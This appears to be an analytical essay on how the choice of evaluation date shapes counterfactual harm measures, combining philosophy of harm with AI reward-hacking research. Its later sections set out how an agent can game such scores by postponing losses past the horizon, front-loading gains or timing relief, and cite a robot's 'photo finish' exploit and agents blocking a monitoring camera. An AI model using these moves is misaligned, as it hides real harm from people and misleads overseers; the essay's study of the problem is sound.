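# The evaluation horizon in counterfactual measures of harm, and how it can be gamed

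## Harm as a comparison of two futures up to a date

Counterfactual harm is the amount by which an act leaves someone worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and researchers in medicine and artificial intelligence have tried to turn it into a number that a doctor or an automated agent could act on. Measuring it means comparing what happened after the act with what would have happened under the alternative. Both courses of events run for years, and the act can leave a person better off in one year and worse off in the next, so reaching a single verdict requires choosing which years count and how much. That choice can determine whether the act is judged harmful, and an agent scored on the measure can improve its score by shifting losses into years that do not count.

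Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, starts with a student who gets a painful vaccine injection. Without it she would have fallen ill and been worse off overall, so the vaccine harms her in one respect but benefits her overall. Even in this simple case, the result depends on the date at which the comparison ends. On the evening of the injection, the vaccine has left her worse off, because she has a sore arm and has not yet avoided any illness. By the end of the winter she has avoided the illness and is better off overall.

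The overall verdict rests on philosophers' counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018) gives the standard wording, that an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Thieme states the account in terms of lifetime welfare, so the last date compared is the end of the person's life. In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) sets out and then argues against a version with degrees, in which an event is harmful to the extent that she would have been better off had it not occurred. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* answers five serious objections. The account remains in dispute, but the formal measures build on its comparison.

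### The baseline and the two streams

The alternative course of events is the baseline. Using the person's earlier condition as the baseline can attribute harm to an act that didn't cause it. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman gives the example of a patient whose disease makes him feel worse and worse. A doctor's treatment slows his decline but doesn't stop it. A before-and-after comparison would count the treatment as harmful because he is worse off than before, even though he would have declined faster without it. A sound baseline includes the disease and leaves out only the treatment.

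The comparison also needs a baseline, which is what happens in place of the act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), who define harm with causal models in *Counterfactual harm*, prefer a specific default action or policy to the mere absence of the act, such as a placebo for judging whether a drug did harm or standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) also uses the existing standard of care as the baseline. From here on, the baseline is held fixed to isolate the effect of the date.

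Year 0 is the year of the act. The person's utility in year t after the act, u(t), is a number for how well off they are that year, and b(t) is their utility in the same year under the baseline. The shortfall in year t is b(t) − u(t), which is negative when the act leaves the person better off that year than under the baseline. The evaluation horizon, T, is the last date whose outcomes enter the comparison. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, can reduce the weight of later years by multiplying it by γ for each further year of delay. With γ = 0.9, a loss next year counts nine tenths as much as an equal loss now. The formulas below omit discounting, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1.

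### Three ways to compare the streams

A snapshot comparison looks at one date only:

snapshot(T) = max{0, b(T) − u(T)}

The "max" sets the result to zero whenever the person is at or above the baseline, because harm is never negative. A five-year survival rate is a snapshot in this sense because it depends only on who is alive at year five.

A running total adds up everything gained and lost from the act to the horizon, and only then asks whether the result is a loss:

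running total(T) = max{0, [b(0) − u(0)] + [b(1) − u(1)] + … + [b(T) − u(T)]}

Years in which the person is ahead count as negative in this sum. Earlier gains therefore offset later losses, which is called netting, and the sum shows harm only once the losses exceed the gains.

It is also possible to add up the bad years alone:

shortfall sum(T) = max{0, b(0) − u(0)} + max{0, b(1) − u(1)} + … + max{0, b(T) − u(T)}

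The only change is that the "max" now applies to each year separately, so a good year contributes zero instead of offsetting a bad one.

The same example applies throughout. Under the baseline, the person's utility is 0 every year. A plan gives them a gain of 15 now and a loss of 60 after n years, and leaves every other year at 0. With n = 6, the harm depends on the rule and the horizon as follows.

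| Rule | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Shortfall sum | 0 | 60 | 60 |

At T = 5 the plan is harmless under every rule. The person is level with the baseline in year 5, 15 ahead in total, and has had no year below it. At T = 6 the snapshot and the shortfall sum are both 60, while the running total is 45 because the early gain of 15 offsets part of the loss. At T = 7 the snapshot returns to 0, because the person is level with the baseline again and the snapshot excludes the 60 they lost the year before. A snapshot can therefore miss a loss if T is too early or too late. The two sums can miss it only if T is too early, because they include every year up to T.

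Choosing a date T does not settle whether to net early gains against later losses. If the loss were 12 instead of 60, the running total would be 0 at every horizon, while the shortfall sum would be 12 from year 6 onward. Whether the running total is too lenient in that case depends on whether an early gain makes up for a later loss to the same person.

The two sums are related by subtraction, since 60 of shortfall minus 15 of gain is 45. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form, in which the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. However, their "max" applies to each possible outcome of an action, not to each year, so the shortfall sum is related to their measure but not identical to it.

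### Horizons that are not the evaluation horizon

Engineers and forecasters also use "horizon" for several other quantities, so it is easy to mistake a short horizon in one of those senses for a short T.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon from the planning horizon. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem's definition of good performance, and the agent's designer cannot change it. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent plans, which is a setting of the planning program and can differ from the evaluation horizon. They show that when a planner has to learn how its environment works from scarce data, a shorter planning horizon can score better over the full evaluation horizon, because looking far ahead leads the planner to fit its plans to accidents in the data. In their experiments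 on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, the best planning horizon tended to be longer when the planner had more data.

In the example, the two kinds of mismatch have different results. Suppose an agent plans five years ahead and its designers score it at T = 6. It takes the plan for the 15, and the harm appears in its score one year past its planning horizon. The designers have a record of the failure and can act on it. An agent that plans ten years ahead but is scored at T = 5 can forecast the loss, but its score gives it no reason to avoid it, and no harm ever appears on the record.

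A training method from Google DeepMind deliberately separates the two horizons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step, while an overseer adds approval to that reward according to how useful the step looks for the future. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports results from a small grid game in which an agent can block the camera that monitors it. The rate of tampering was 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under the method with approval that matched the intended behaviour. The short planning horizon would not by itself prevent the 15-and-60 plan, because an agent that looks one step ahead takes the 15 at once unless the overseer foresees the 60 and lowers its approval of the step.

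Training an agent in short episodes need not shorten the evaluation horizon. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, engineers usually let it act for a fixed number of steps, then reset the environment and start again. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit. In some tasks the limit is the actual end, and only the rewards up to T matter. Other tasks have no natural end, and the resets just give the agent more varied experience. For these, they add an estimate at each cut-off of the rewards that would have followed. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The method depends on a reliable estimate at the cut-off, and one that left out the loss in year 6 would bring back the blind spot.

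A forecasting model's range is a limit on knowledge. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, define this range as the longest lead time at which a forecast still beats a naive one, which here assumes that the last measured value will persist. They forecast particle pollution in the Spanish city of Elche up to seven days ahead. In a test on a single held-out year, a machine-learning model beat the naive forecast at every lead time. When it was updated monthly, as in a working service, it did worse on average than the naive forecast at one and three days and better only from five days on. Their formula gives a range of seven days in both tests, and they warn against interpreting that number on its own.

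Such ranges also change as methods improve. Meteorologists long thought that detailed weather forecasts were limited to about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) obtained useful forecasts beyond 30 days by optimising the starting conditions for forecasts across 2020. No one yet knows whether such starting conditions can be found in real time.

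Forecasting is even harder for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that small errors at one step feed into the prediction of the next, and that a planner optimising against the model may choose actions that look valuable only because the model is wrong about them. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the range over which a model is useful for choosing actions from its ability to predict. These limits have no bearing on what T should be, because a loss of 60 in year 6 is just as large when no model can predict it. A short forecasting range limits what anyone can calculate in advance, but setting T at the edge of that range counts everything unknown as zero.

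More recently, "time horizon" has come to mean the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this usage, which was made familiar by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system with a time horizon of many hours can still be scored only on what happens in the first five minutes.

### What gaming means

To game the evaluation horizon is to improve a score through when outcomes fall, without making them better for anyone. Suppose the loss of 60 would have come in year 5, and the agent delays it to year 6. At T = 5 the shortfall sum drops from 60 to 0 and the running total from 45 to 0, yet the person still loses 60. This is postponement. Front-loading works on the gains. If the 15 would have arrived in year 8 and the agent brings it forward to year 0, the running total at T = 6 falls from 60 to 45,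 though the person receives the same 15 either way. (Delay can be a real good, of course. Someone who would much rather fall ill at eighty than at forty gains from a postponement, and a faithful utility stream would contain that gain. The word "gaming" applies to whatever part of the improvement is left once such gains are in the numbers.)

This is a special case of what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which, as Farquhar and colleagues put it, an agent achieves a high reward in a way its designer would not want if they understood it. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Pardo and colleagues give a very simple example. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, and an agent that can tell how much time remains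 learns to wait until the last step and then jump. Its total reward is 1, but would have been −1 if the episode had continued for two more steps after the jump.

The same researchers found this behaviour in the hopping robot when they gave it a real limit of 300 steps and added the remaining time to its inputs. It learned to gain distance by flinging itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A simple learning program learned to do this because its score rewarded distance up to a date, and it needed no notion of an evaluator. The version without the remaining time as an input did not learn to do it. However, an agent does not always need to track the time. The 15-and-60 plan already includes the delay, so an agent that merely ranks its options by their score at T = 5 will choose it over doing nothing.

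Ordinary product testing can have the same structure. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for their users' well-being, argues that tests confined to a single conversation capture how good a reply seems at the time but largely miss delayed effects such as regret, entrenched beliefs and growing over-reliance. It cites families who describe weeks of increasing dependence and social withdrawal, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These reports of individual cases do not measure how much any model's rating benefited from the delay in harm. But they make it plausible that a developer who selects models on first impressions will favour some whose harms appear after the rating, even if nobody planned it.

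## When a person counts as harmed

Delaying a loss past the evaluation horizon games the score only if the loss was harm in the first place, so it matters how moral philosophers define harm and whether their definitions set a date for assessing it. The leading definition, the counterfactual comparative account, compares whole lives, so it sets no cutoff before the end of a life. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defines an event as overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest possible world is the course of events that most resembles the actual one but lacks the event.

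### Overall harm, harm in a respect and harm at a time

Rabenberg (2015) explains in *Harm* that an event is an overall harm if it is harmful on balance, counting all its good and bad features. It is a harm in a respect, or a pro tanto harm, if it has at least one harmful feature. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury is a harm in a respect even if the bonus she receives leaves her better off overall. This distinction doesn't depend on timing, because the injury would still be a harm in a respect if she received the bonus at the same moment.

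Harm at a time does depend on a date. Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, set out the formula that the philosopher Neil Feit uses for it:

value of an event for a person at t = their well-being at t − their well-being at t in the nearest world without the event

In the earlier notation, this is u(t) − b(t), the shortfall with its sign reversed. A snapshot comparison at T therefore measures only harm at T. A running total measures overall harm if both versions of the life end before T and the value of a life is just the sum of the value of its years. The shortfall sum measures neither harm at T nor overall harm, since it can be positive for an act that is good for the person overall.

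An evaluator who stops at year 5 has therefore measured harm only up to that year, which may or may not be a good guide to harm over the person's whole life.

### Worse off than before

On the temporal account, someone suffers harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before. One attraction of this account is that it requires no claim about what would have happened otherwise. But most philosophers reject it because of cases like Immerman's declining patient, whose treatment it seems to classify as a harm.

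Unruh answers that critics confuse whether a person is in a harmed state with whether someone has harmed them. She argues that the patient is in a harmed state, because he has lost well-being. It would be implausible to say that the doctor harmed him, but the temporal account doesn't imply this, since it covers only the state. She treats a delayed recovery the same way. If a drug keeps a patient ill for longer, the patient is no worse off than on the day before taking it, but is still worse off than before falling ill. The harm grows more severe the longer it lasts.

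This defence doesn't cover someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh therefore adds a non-comparative test. On her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if and only if things are going badly for them (ill-being) or their well-being is lower than it was before. The ill-being test counts the person born with the painful condition as harmed. The comparison with the past counts a brilliant professor as harmed if she takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points, because she has lost something even though she isn't badly off.

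Unruh suggests a deliberately simple measure of severity, which multiplies the size of a loss by the time until it is recovered. A fall in well-being from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years comes to 500, so duration matters as it does in a running total. The temporal account also needs a date for "before". In the delayed recovery, the patient has lost nothing compared with yesterday but a lot compared with last year, and Unruh's verdict depends on using a date when the patient was healthy. An evaluator could choose this earlier date to suit the verdict just as easily as the later date of evaluation.

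The hybrid account is also difficult to use for scoring an agent. A score is supposed to measure what the agent did to people, which Unruh deliberately leaves out of her account. She suggests that the counterfactual account explains intuitions about harming, even though she rejects it as an account of harm.

### A painful treatment that later saves a life

Suppose a patient has a utility of 20 in each year of ordinary health. Without treatment, she dies at the end of year 2. A painful treatment cuts her utility to 5 in year 0, after which she lives in ordinary health to the end of year 9. Each year after death counts as 0.

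The running total is 15 at T = 0, T = 1 and T = 2. At T = 3 she gains a year of life that she would otherwise have missed, the total falls to −5, and the measured harm drops to 0. By the end of year 9 she is 125 ahead. On the counterfactual account, the treatment was therefore good for her overall, although it was a harm in a respect and a harm at the time. An agent scored on the running total at T = 2 would have a reason to withhold the treatment. As with the vaccine, this happens because the comparison stops too soon, not because anyone is gaming the measure.

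The shortfall sum is 15 at every horizon, however long she lives. This sum is acceptable as a record of what she went through, but an agent told to minimise it would still withhold the treatment, because refusing all netting also stops later gains from justifying early pain.

The temporal account has a different problem. Immerman imagines pushing a pedestrian out of the path of a distracted driver, which leaves the pedestrian with a skinned knee. The push makes the pedestrian worse off than before, so even a version of the temporal account that counts only what the act itself causes classifies it as harm. Immerman thinks the push plainly benefits the pedestrian, all things considered. Unruh can say that the pedestrian is in a harmed state without saying whether the push was a harming, but that reply doesn't settle whether the rescuer should push.

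The hybrid account also does not give an agent a single total to work from. In Unruh's example, a fairy reduces Cinderella's severe toothache without curing it. Cinderella is in a harmed state because some pain remains and in a benefited state because the pain has eased. Unruh argues against adding the two together because they refer to different baselines. She illustrates the problem with Ann, who has fallen from 15 to 5, and Bob, who has always been at −5. Subtracting Ann's remaining 5 from her loss of 10 gives a net harm of 5, the same as Bob's, which Unruh finds very implausible.

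### Death and the missing subject

The zeros entered for the years after death are controversial. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, because they are alive until it comes and no longer exist to suffer anything afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), revised in July 2026, calls this perhaps the most influential case against the view that death can harm its victim. The standard reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had. Comparing their actual life with that one reveals the harm. Pitcovski points out that someone who dies at twenty need not undergo any bad state as a result, so there is no harm on an account that counts only an event's bad effects.

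According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, there is now a consensus that death harms its victim by deprivation, but philosophers still disagree about who is harmed and when. Some say that a death is bad for its victim eternally, or at no particular time. Others place the harm at the moment of death, or before it, while the victim still exists to be harmed. Feit places it after death, in the years the victim would have enjoyed. If Michael Jackson had not died when he did, his well-being would have been positive at some later times. Feit holds that Jackson's actual well-being at those times is zero, so his death is bad for him then.

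Feit argues that someone who doesn't exist can have a well-being of zero. On the simplifying assumption that well-being consists of pleasure and pain, a living person can be at zero because the two balance or because they feel neither. A dead person also feels neither, so Feit concludes that they too are at zero. He adds that a statement about a person can be true of a time or a possible world in which that person doesn't exist.

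Carlson and Johansson reply that this is circular. Perhaps feeling neither pleasure nor pain puts a person at zero only if the person exists. Other scales seem to work that way. Jackson now has no wealth and no debts, but it would be odd to conclude that he is poorer than most Americans and richer than some. A shoe also feels nothing, and few would say that its well-being is zero. Feit can restrict the claim to things that could have had positive or negative well-being at some time. Then Jackson is at zero and the shoe has no level, even though neither has any mental states, and it is hard to see how a theory based on pleasure and pain could explain the difference. Theories on which a good life requires friendship and knowledge also face a problem, because the dead have neither, and someone with neither might be well below zero.

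These objections make it doubtful that zero describes the condition of the dead. They matter much less for a whole-life comparison, which can total a person's well-being over the years they lived, total it over the years they would have lived, and take the difference. A zero in a missing year then means only that the year adds nothing to the total. A snapshot has a more serious problem, because it requires a level of well-being on a date when the person may not have one. If the evaluator responds by dropping the dead from the comparison, the years they would have lived are left out too, and killing them counts as harmless. A follow-up survey of survivors only has this flaw.

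Deaths also create a problem about where the comparison should start. Pitcovski imagines an army that will torture everyone in a town for life unless the townspeople execute one person by midnight. A lottery picks Joseph, who dies of an agonising poison. If the closest world without his death is one in which the lottery picked someone else, the whole-life comparison includes the agony in the harm of his death, even though the agony came before it. If the closest world is one in which he survives the poison, the town has executed no one and he faces a lifetime of torture, so his death counts as good for him.

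Pitcovski rejects counting only what happens from the death onward, using the example of Ina, a medical student. Ina catches a disease, misses the exams that would have made her the youngest doctor ever, and later dies of the disease. In the nearest world where she doesn't die then, she never caught it. The comparison from her death onward therefore includes the later rewards of her early degree, which she had already lost because of the illness. The problem is smaller when the event is an agent's own act and the baseline branches off at that act, because everything earlier is then the same in both streams.

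### Deaths that would have come anyway

Suppose an attacker kills someone at the start of year 2 who would otherwise have died of an illness at the start of year 8. The victim's utility while alive is 10 a year, and the years after death again count as 0.

| Horizon | Snapshot | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 5 | 10 | 40 |
| T = 10 | 0 | 60 |

At year 1 the killing hasn't happened yet. By year 10 the person would have been dead anyway, so the snapshot shows no difference, while the running total shows the six lost years. Here too the snapshot is taken too late. Because everyone dies eventually, a snapshot taken two centuries from now would show no harm to the victim of any killing committed today.

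Catching up can also be gradual. Unruh discusses Dora, who would have had a well-being of 100 every year for a century. A potion drops her well-being to 0, and it then rises by 1 a year until it reaches 100, when she dies. She loses 100 in the first year, 99 in the second, and so on down to 0, for a total of 5,050. A snapshot taken in her final year shows none of this loss.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot clearly identify. One of two neighboring camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill them all. The drone bombs to protect the refugees but hits their camp. If it had held its fire, the rebels would have killed the same people. Beckers and colleagues still think the drone harmed the refugees. They classify the case as late preemption,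 in which one event brings about an outcome before another event can.

If the rebels planned to attack the next morning, a snapshot at noon shows no harm, while a running total shows one lost night for each refugee. The running total correctly registers harm, but one night seems a very small loss for a massacre. The interval is even shorter in an example Beckers and colleagues repeat from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The running total is then one lost millisecond of life.

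So accumulating the loss fixes the mistake about dates but doesn't settle how to treat preemption. Beckers and colleagues use a theory of causation that lets them hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and then consider what would have happened without the heart attack. They mention that one can also time-stamp the variables, so that being alive at one moment and being alive at the next are separate facts. Hanna defends the counterfactual account by distinguishing overall harm from harm in a respect. According to Pitcovski, Feit looks for the group of events that together left the person worse off. In the drone case, that group would contain both the bombing and the rebels' preparations, because the refugees would have lived on had neither happened. On Unruh's hybrid account, leaving the victim in a bad state can count as harm without any such comparison, as when someone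 breaks a man's nose that another assailant would have broken anyway.

One night is the right answer if the number is meant to measure how much life the refugees lost because of the drone, but it can't be used to determine who is responsible for their deaths, whatever T we choose.

### Depletion and people who would not have existed

In Derek Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up resources it could have conserved. People do better for a time, but much later people do far worse than people would have done under conservation. Such a large policy also changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation. Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, concludes that the policy doesn't harm these particular people, provided their lives are worth living, although it appears to. Philosophers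 call this the non-identity problem.

Suppose everyone alive now gains 5 a year from depletion. In year 200 the people who exist have a utility of 40, whereas under conservation a different set of people, equally numerous, would have had 100. A person-by-person comparison measures each later person against how they would have fared under conservation. If people who never exist have no well-being, the later people have no baseline. If their baseline is instead set to 0, following Feit, each of them is better off by 40. Neither approach counts any of them as harmed, so moving T from year 50 to year 500 adds more people without adding any harm. A discount factor would only shrink the later loss, which this method already misses.

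Feit's zeros cause a further difficulty. He accepts that coming into existence can harm someone whose life is miserable, but denies that being prevented from existing can harm anyone, since only actual people can be harmed. Carlson and Johansson argue that his view implies otherwise. If a person is at zero in a world where they never exist, and would otherwise have had a happy life, then by his own formula the event that prevented their existence made them worse off. The victims of depletion would then be the people who were never born and would have been at 100. Carlson and Johansson reject that conclusion as firmly as Feit does, and treat it as a reason to give up the zeros.

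One response is to stop comparing outcomes person by person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that philosophers most often blame the problem on the intuition that a bad act must be bad for someone. If that intuition is false, morality may be at least partly impersonal, and one world can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. An evaluator could then compare the whole population in year 200 under each policy and find a shortfall of 60 per head, regardless of who the people are. The horizon matters again with this method, since at T = 50 depletion still looks like pure gain. However, the result no longer measures harm to a person. Some impersonal theories also lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well.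 That problem doesn't arise in the example, where the populations are the same size, but it would if the policy changed the number of people.

Non-comparative accounts still require a harmed person, but they don't compare that person's condition with a baseline. Rabenberg discusses Seana Shiffrin's view, on which a harm is a condition sharply at odds with a person's will, and a broader view, close to Elizabeth Harman's, on which a person is harmed if they are in a bad state. The broader view can set an acceptable level for each part of a good life, such as health or friendship. In Depletion, where the later people are at 40, all of them are in a harmed state if the acceptable level is 50, whether or not they would otherwise have existed, but none is if the level is 30. The result now depends on the threshold instead of the baseline, so Parfit's problem remains when the later people have worse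 lives than others would have had but are still above the threshold. Unruh's hybrid account has the same limit, because on that account being born harms someone only if there is ill-being.

Rabenberg also thinks that thresholds misjudge ordinary cases. If a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence, the genius has been harmed without being badly off in intelligence. He also imagines a magician who gives a new arm to someone who has lost one. The new arm hurts when raised and often falls asleep, so the recipient is still below a reasonable standard of health, but it would be strange to say that the magician harmed them. Both examples suggest that a person's history matters as well as their present state, so there is reason not to use the threshold alone, even if it helps with Depletion.

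### Whether context fixes the comparison

Each account so far assumes that there is one right comparison, but the philosopher Alastair Norcross denies this. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, sets out Norcross's view and argues against it. For Norcross, an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative that is, largely through what the speakers have in mind. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate, and without a will he would have inherited all of it. If the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole sum, it is true to say that the will harmed him, but if it is about how badly he treated his father and how little he deserved, it is true to say that the will benefited him. On this view, the only basic facts are that an act leaves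 someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another would have.

Norcross reaches this view by rejecting three accounts of what would have happened without the act. Eggleston also rejects one of them, which compares the act with whatever the agent would most likely have done otherwise. On that account, a violent man benefits his victim by choking her whenever he would otherwise have done something worse. Eggleston defends the other two, on which the agent does nothing or isn't there at all. He and Norcross disagree about a case with one hundred buttons. If nobody presses anything, a victim suffers excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 removes it. The agent presses 99. Norcross thinks this obviously harms the victim, who needn't have suffered at all. Eggleston thinks it benefits the victim by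 a tiny amount, though only a monster would have chosen it. He then adds eleven buttons, ten of which are worse than pressing nothing. He finds it even clearer in this version that pressing 99 is a small benefit, and he doubts that adding options nobody uses should change the verdict.

Eggleston objects that contextualism would let someone say truthfully, "I was right yesterday to call that act a harming, but it was not a harming." Competent speakers know that "here" and "I" change reference between conversations, but they don't treat "harm" that way. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that Eggleston's own account has some of the same supposed problems. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it hard to specify the appropriate alternative and prefers a contrastive view that doesn't depend on singling one out.

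The dispute is about the alternative, but it extends to the date. If the conversation can determine the comparison, a nurse asking about tonight's pain and a surgeon asking about the next decade may both be right when they disagree about whether a treatment harmed the patient. Eggleston's objection is weaker for dates than for alternatives. People readily say that an operation had left someone worse off by Friday and better off by the summer, and this doesn't sound contradictory because the sentence states both dates. Claims about overall harm don't state a date, and for these Eggleston's view gives firmer guidance, since it holds the alternative fixed as inaction or absence and counts the whole life.

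His view gives the designer of a score a default for T, the end of the affected person's life, and a score taken at any earlier date is an estimate open to correction. Norcross's view gives no default, so the designer has to state the date as well as the alternative. The agent under evaluation should not choose either, because it could report its results for whichever date makes them look best.

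## Moving losses past the date of comparison

Taking the choice of date away from an agent stops it from reporting whichever result looks best. The agent can still arrange outcomes around the date its designers chose. The argument that this will tend to happen has three premises:

1. Measured harm depends only on outcomes up to T.
2. Some plans move a loss past T at a lower cost to the agent than the penalty the loss would have attracted.
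3. The agent's designers select or train it on the measured score.

If all three are true, selection and training favour plans that move losses past T, even over plans that do less harm.

Suppose someone will lose 60 in year 5 unless the agent acts. The designers measure harm by the running total at T = 5 and take one point off the agent's score for each unit. The agent can prevent the loss by neglecting work worth 20 points, or delay it a year by neglecting work worth 5 points.

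| Choice | Agent's score at T = 5 | Agent's score at T = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the loss in year 5 | −60 | −60 |
| Prevent the loss | −20 | −20 |
| Delay the loss to year 6 | −5 | −65 |

Delay is the best choice if harm is measured at T = 5 and the worst if it is measured a year later. A heavier penalty for harm doesn't help. At ten points per unit of harm, leaving the loss in place would take 600 points off the agent's score, but prevention would still take off 20 and delay 5. The agent would have more reason to keep the loss out of its score, but no more reason to prevent the loss rather than delay it.

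The example also shows a gap in the argument. The premise about cost implies only that delaying a loss scores better than leaving it where it is. Delay scores better than prevention only if the agent also gives up fewer points to delay the loss than to prevent it. Had delay meant giving up 30 points, the agent would have prevented the loss. The argument is therefore strongest when delaying a loss costs far less than preventing it, as with patching a bridge instead of rebuilding it.

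### Three moves and the rules they defeat

Delaying a loss past T defeats every comparison rule, because none of them counts anything after T. Two other moves work within the horizon, and each defeats only one rule.

An agent can hide a loss from the running total by front-loading a benefit. Suppose the person loses 60 in year 5 and is due a payment worth 60 in year 8, which they would also receive under the baseline. If the agent pays it in year 0 instead, this cancels the loss in the sum at T = 5. The person has gained nothing, because they will not receive the payment in year 8.

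An agent can hide earlier losses from a snapshot by restoring the victim to the baseline at the date of comparison. Suppose the person loses 20 in each of years 1 to 5, and the agent can restore them to the baseline for only one year. The relief is worth the same to them in any year. Relief in year 2 leaves the snapshot at T = 5 unchanged, but relief in year 5 reduces it to 0. A late snapshot also misses the losses of victims who gradually catch up with the baseline, but in this example the agent chooses when the recovery happens.

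| Move | Snapshot at T = 5 | Running total at T = 5 | Shortfall sum at T = 5 | Net loss over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a loss of 60 from year 5 to year 6 | 60 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| Bring a payment of 60 forward from year 8 to year 0 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 0 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Move one year's relief from year 2 to year 5 | 20 → 0 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 |

The shortfall sum can't be gamed by front-loading or the timed repair, but it also penalises a painful treatment that saves a life. Postponing a loss past T gets round all three rules, so changing the rule can't solve the problem without also changing T or what the evaluator records at T.

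### How ranking selects bad plans

A developer can end up choosing plans with late losses without looking for a loophole. Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 plans. Ten follow the earlier example, with a gain of 15 now and a loss of 60 in year 6. The other 990 bring immediate gains spread evenly between 0 and 10, with no later losses. The developer ranks all the plans by total gain or loss up to year 5.

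The ten bad plans score 15 each and the best of the others scores 10, so the bad plans take the first ten places. Adopting the top plan leaves the person 45 worse off. Picking a plan at random would have left them 4.5 better off on average. If the developer had ranked the plans at T = 6, the ten bad plans would have come last and the top plan would have been a sound one worth 10.

These plans rank first because of their early gain of 15. If the developer had looked at measured harm alone, all 1,000 plans would have tied at 0, and a random choice would have had a 1% chance of picking a bad one. But if each sound plan involved some minor early harm, like the sore arm after a vaccine, only the ten bad plans would be at 0, and a ranking by harm would also put them first.

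A wider search makes a bad result more likely. An agent that examines 10 of the 1,000 plans at random and takes the best has about a 10% chance of ending up with a bad one. With 100 plans the chance is about 65%, and with all 1,000 it is certain. Considering more options would normally make an agent more useful, but here it makes the agent more likely to find plans whose scores are misleadingly good.

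### Objections to the premises

Someone could object that signs of a later loss are often visible at T. An unpaid loan is on the books before it falls due, and a scan can reveal a tumour years before it causes pain. An evaluator who looks for such signs can count a loss before it happens. Pardo and colleagues do something similar when they add an estimate at each cut-off.

As the objection says, designers don't have to use a measure that ignores everything after T. But if the measure includes a forecast, ranking will favour the plans whose losses the forecast misses. If an inspection in year 5 exposes nine of the ten bad plans, the tenth still scores 15 and comes first. Inspection helps much more when the agent examines fewer plans. If the agent examines only 100, inspection cuts the chance of choosing a bad one from about 65% to 10%.

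Many harms can't be moved. A car, for example, injures a pedestrian on impact. This limits where the argument applies, but the premise requires only that some losses can be moved, and ten plans in a thousand were enough to spoil the ranking. An agent may not need to move anything, because some options, such as those that lead to debt or addiction, naturally cause their harm late. Even if delay makes a loss grow, the growth also falls after T and isn't counted.

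Setting a later T makes it harder to postpone losses beyond that date, since a landlord can put off a repair for a month more easily than for twenty years. It also means that fewer harms fall after T without anyone having delayed them.

Another objection to the premise about selection and training is that an agent has no reason to aim at T if it doesn't know T or isn't rewarded for low harm. This is true of aims, and the hopping robot learned its last-second leap only when it could track the time remaining. Designers can therefore hide or randomise the date to protect against moves that depend on knowing it, such as delivering relief just before a snapshot. But hiding the date doesn't help against a plan that simply takes a long time to go wrong. The 1,000 plans in the example had no aims, and the developer still picked the worst of them by ranking them.

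If the harm score is used only to monitor an agent, and not to reward it, there is no pressure to move losses past the date of comparison unless someone acts on the results. A company that tests five models and releases the one with the lowest measured harm has selected for a low score, even if it never used the score in training.

### Indifference and search

An agent is indifferent to what follows T if later outcomes make no difference to its choices. Such an agent takes the 15-and-60 plan for the 15, and would take it just as readily if the 60 fell in year 40. An agent searches for exploits if it looks for ways to move losses past T. It will give something up to delay a loss from year 5 to year 6.

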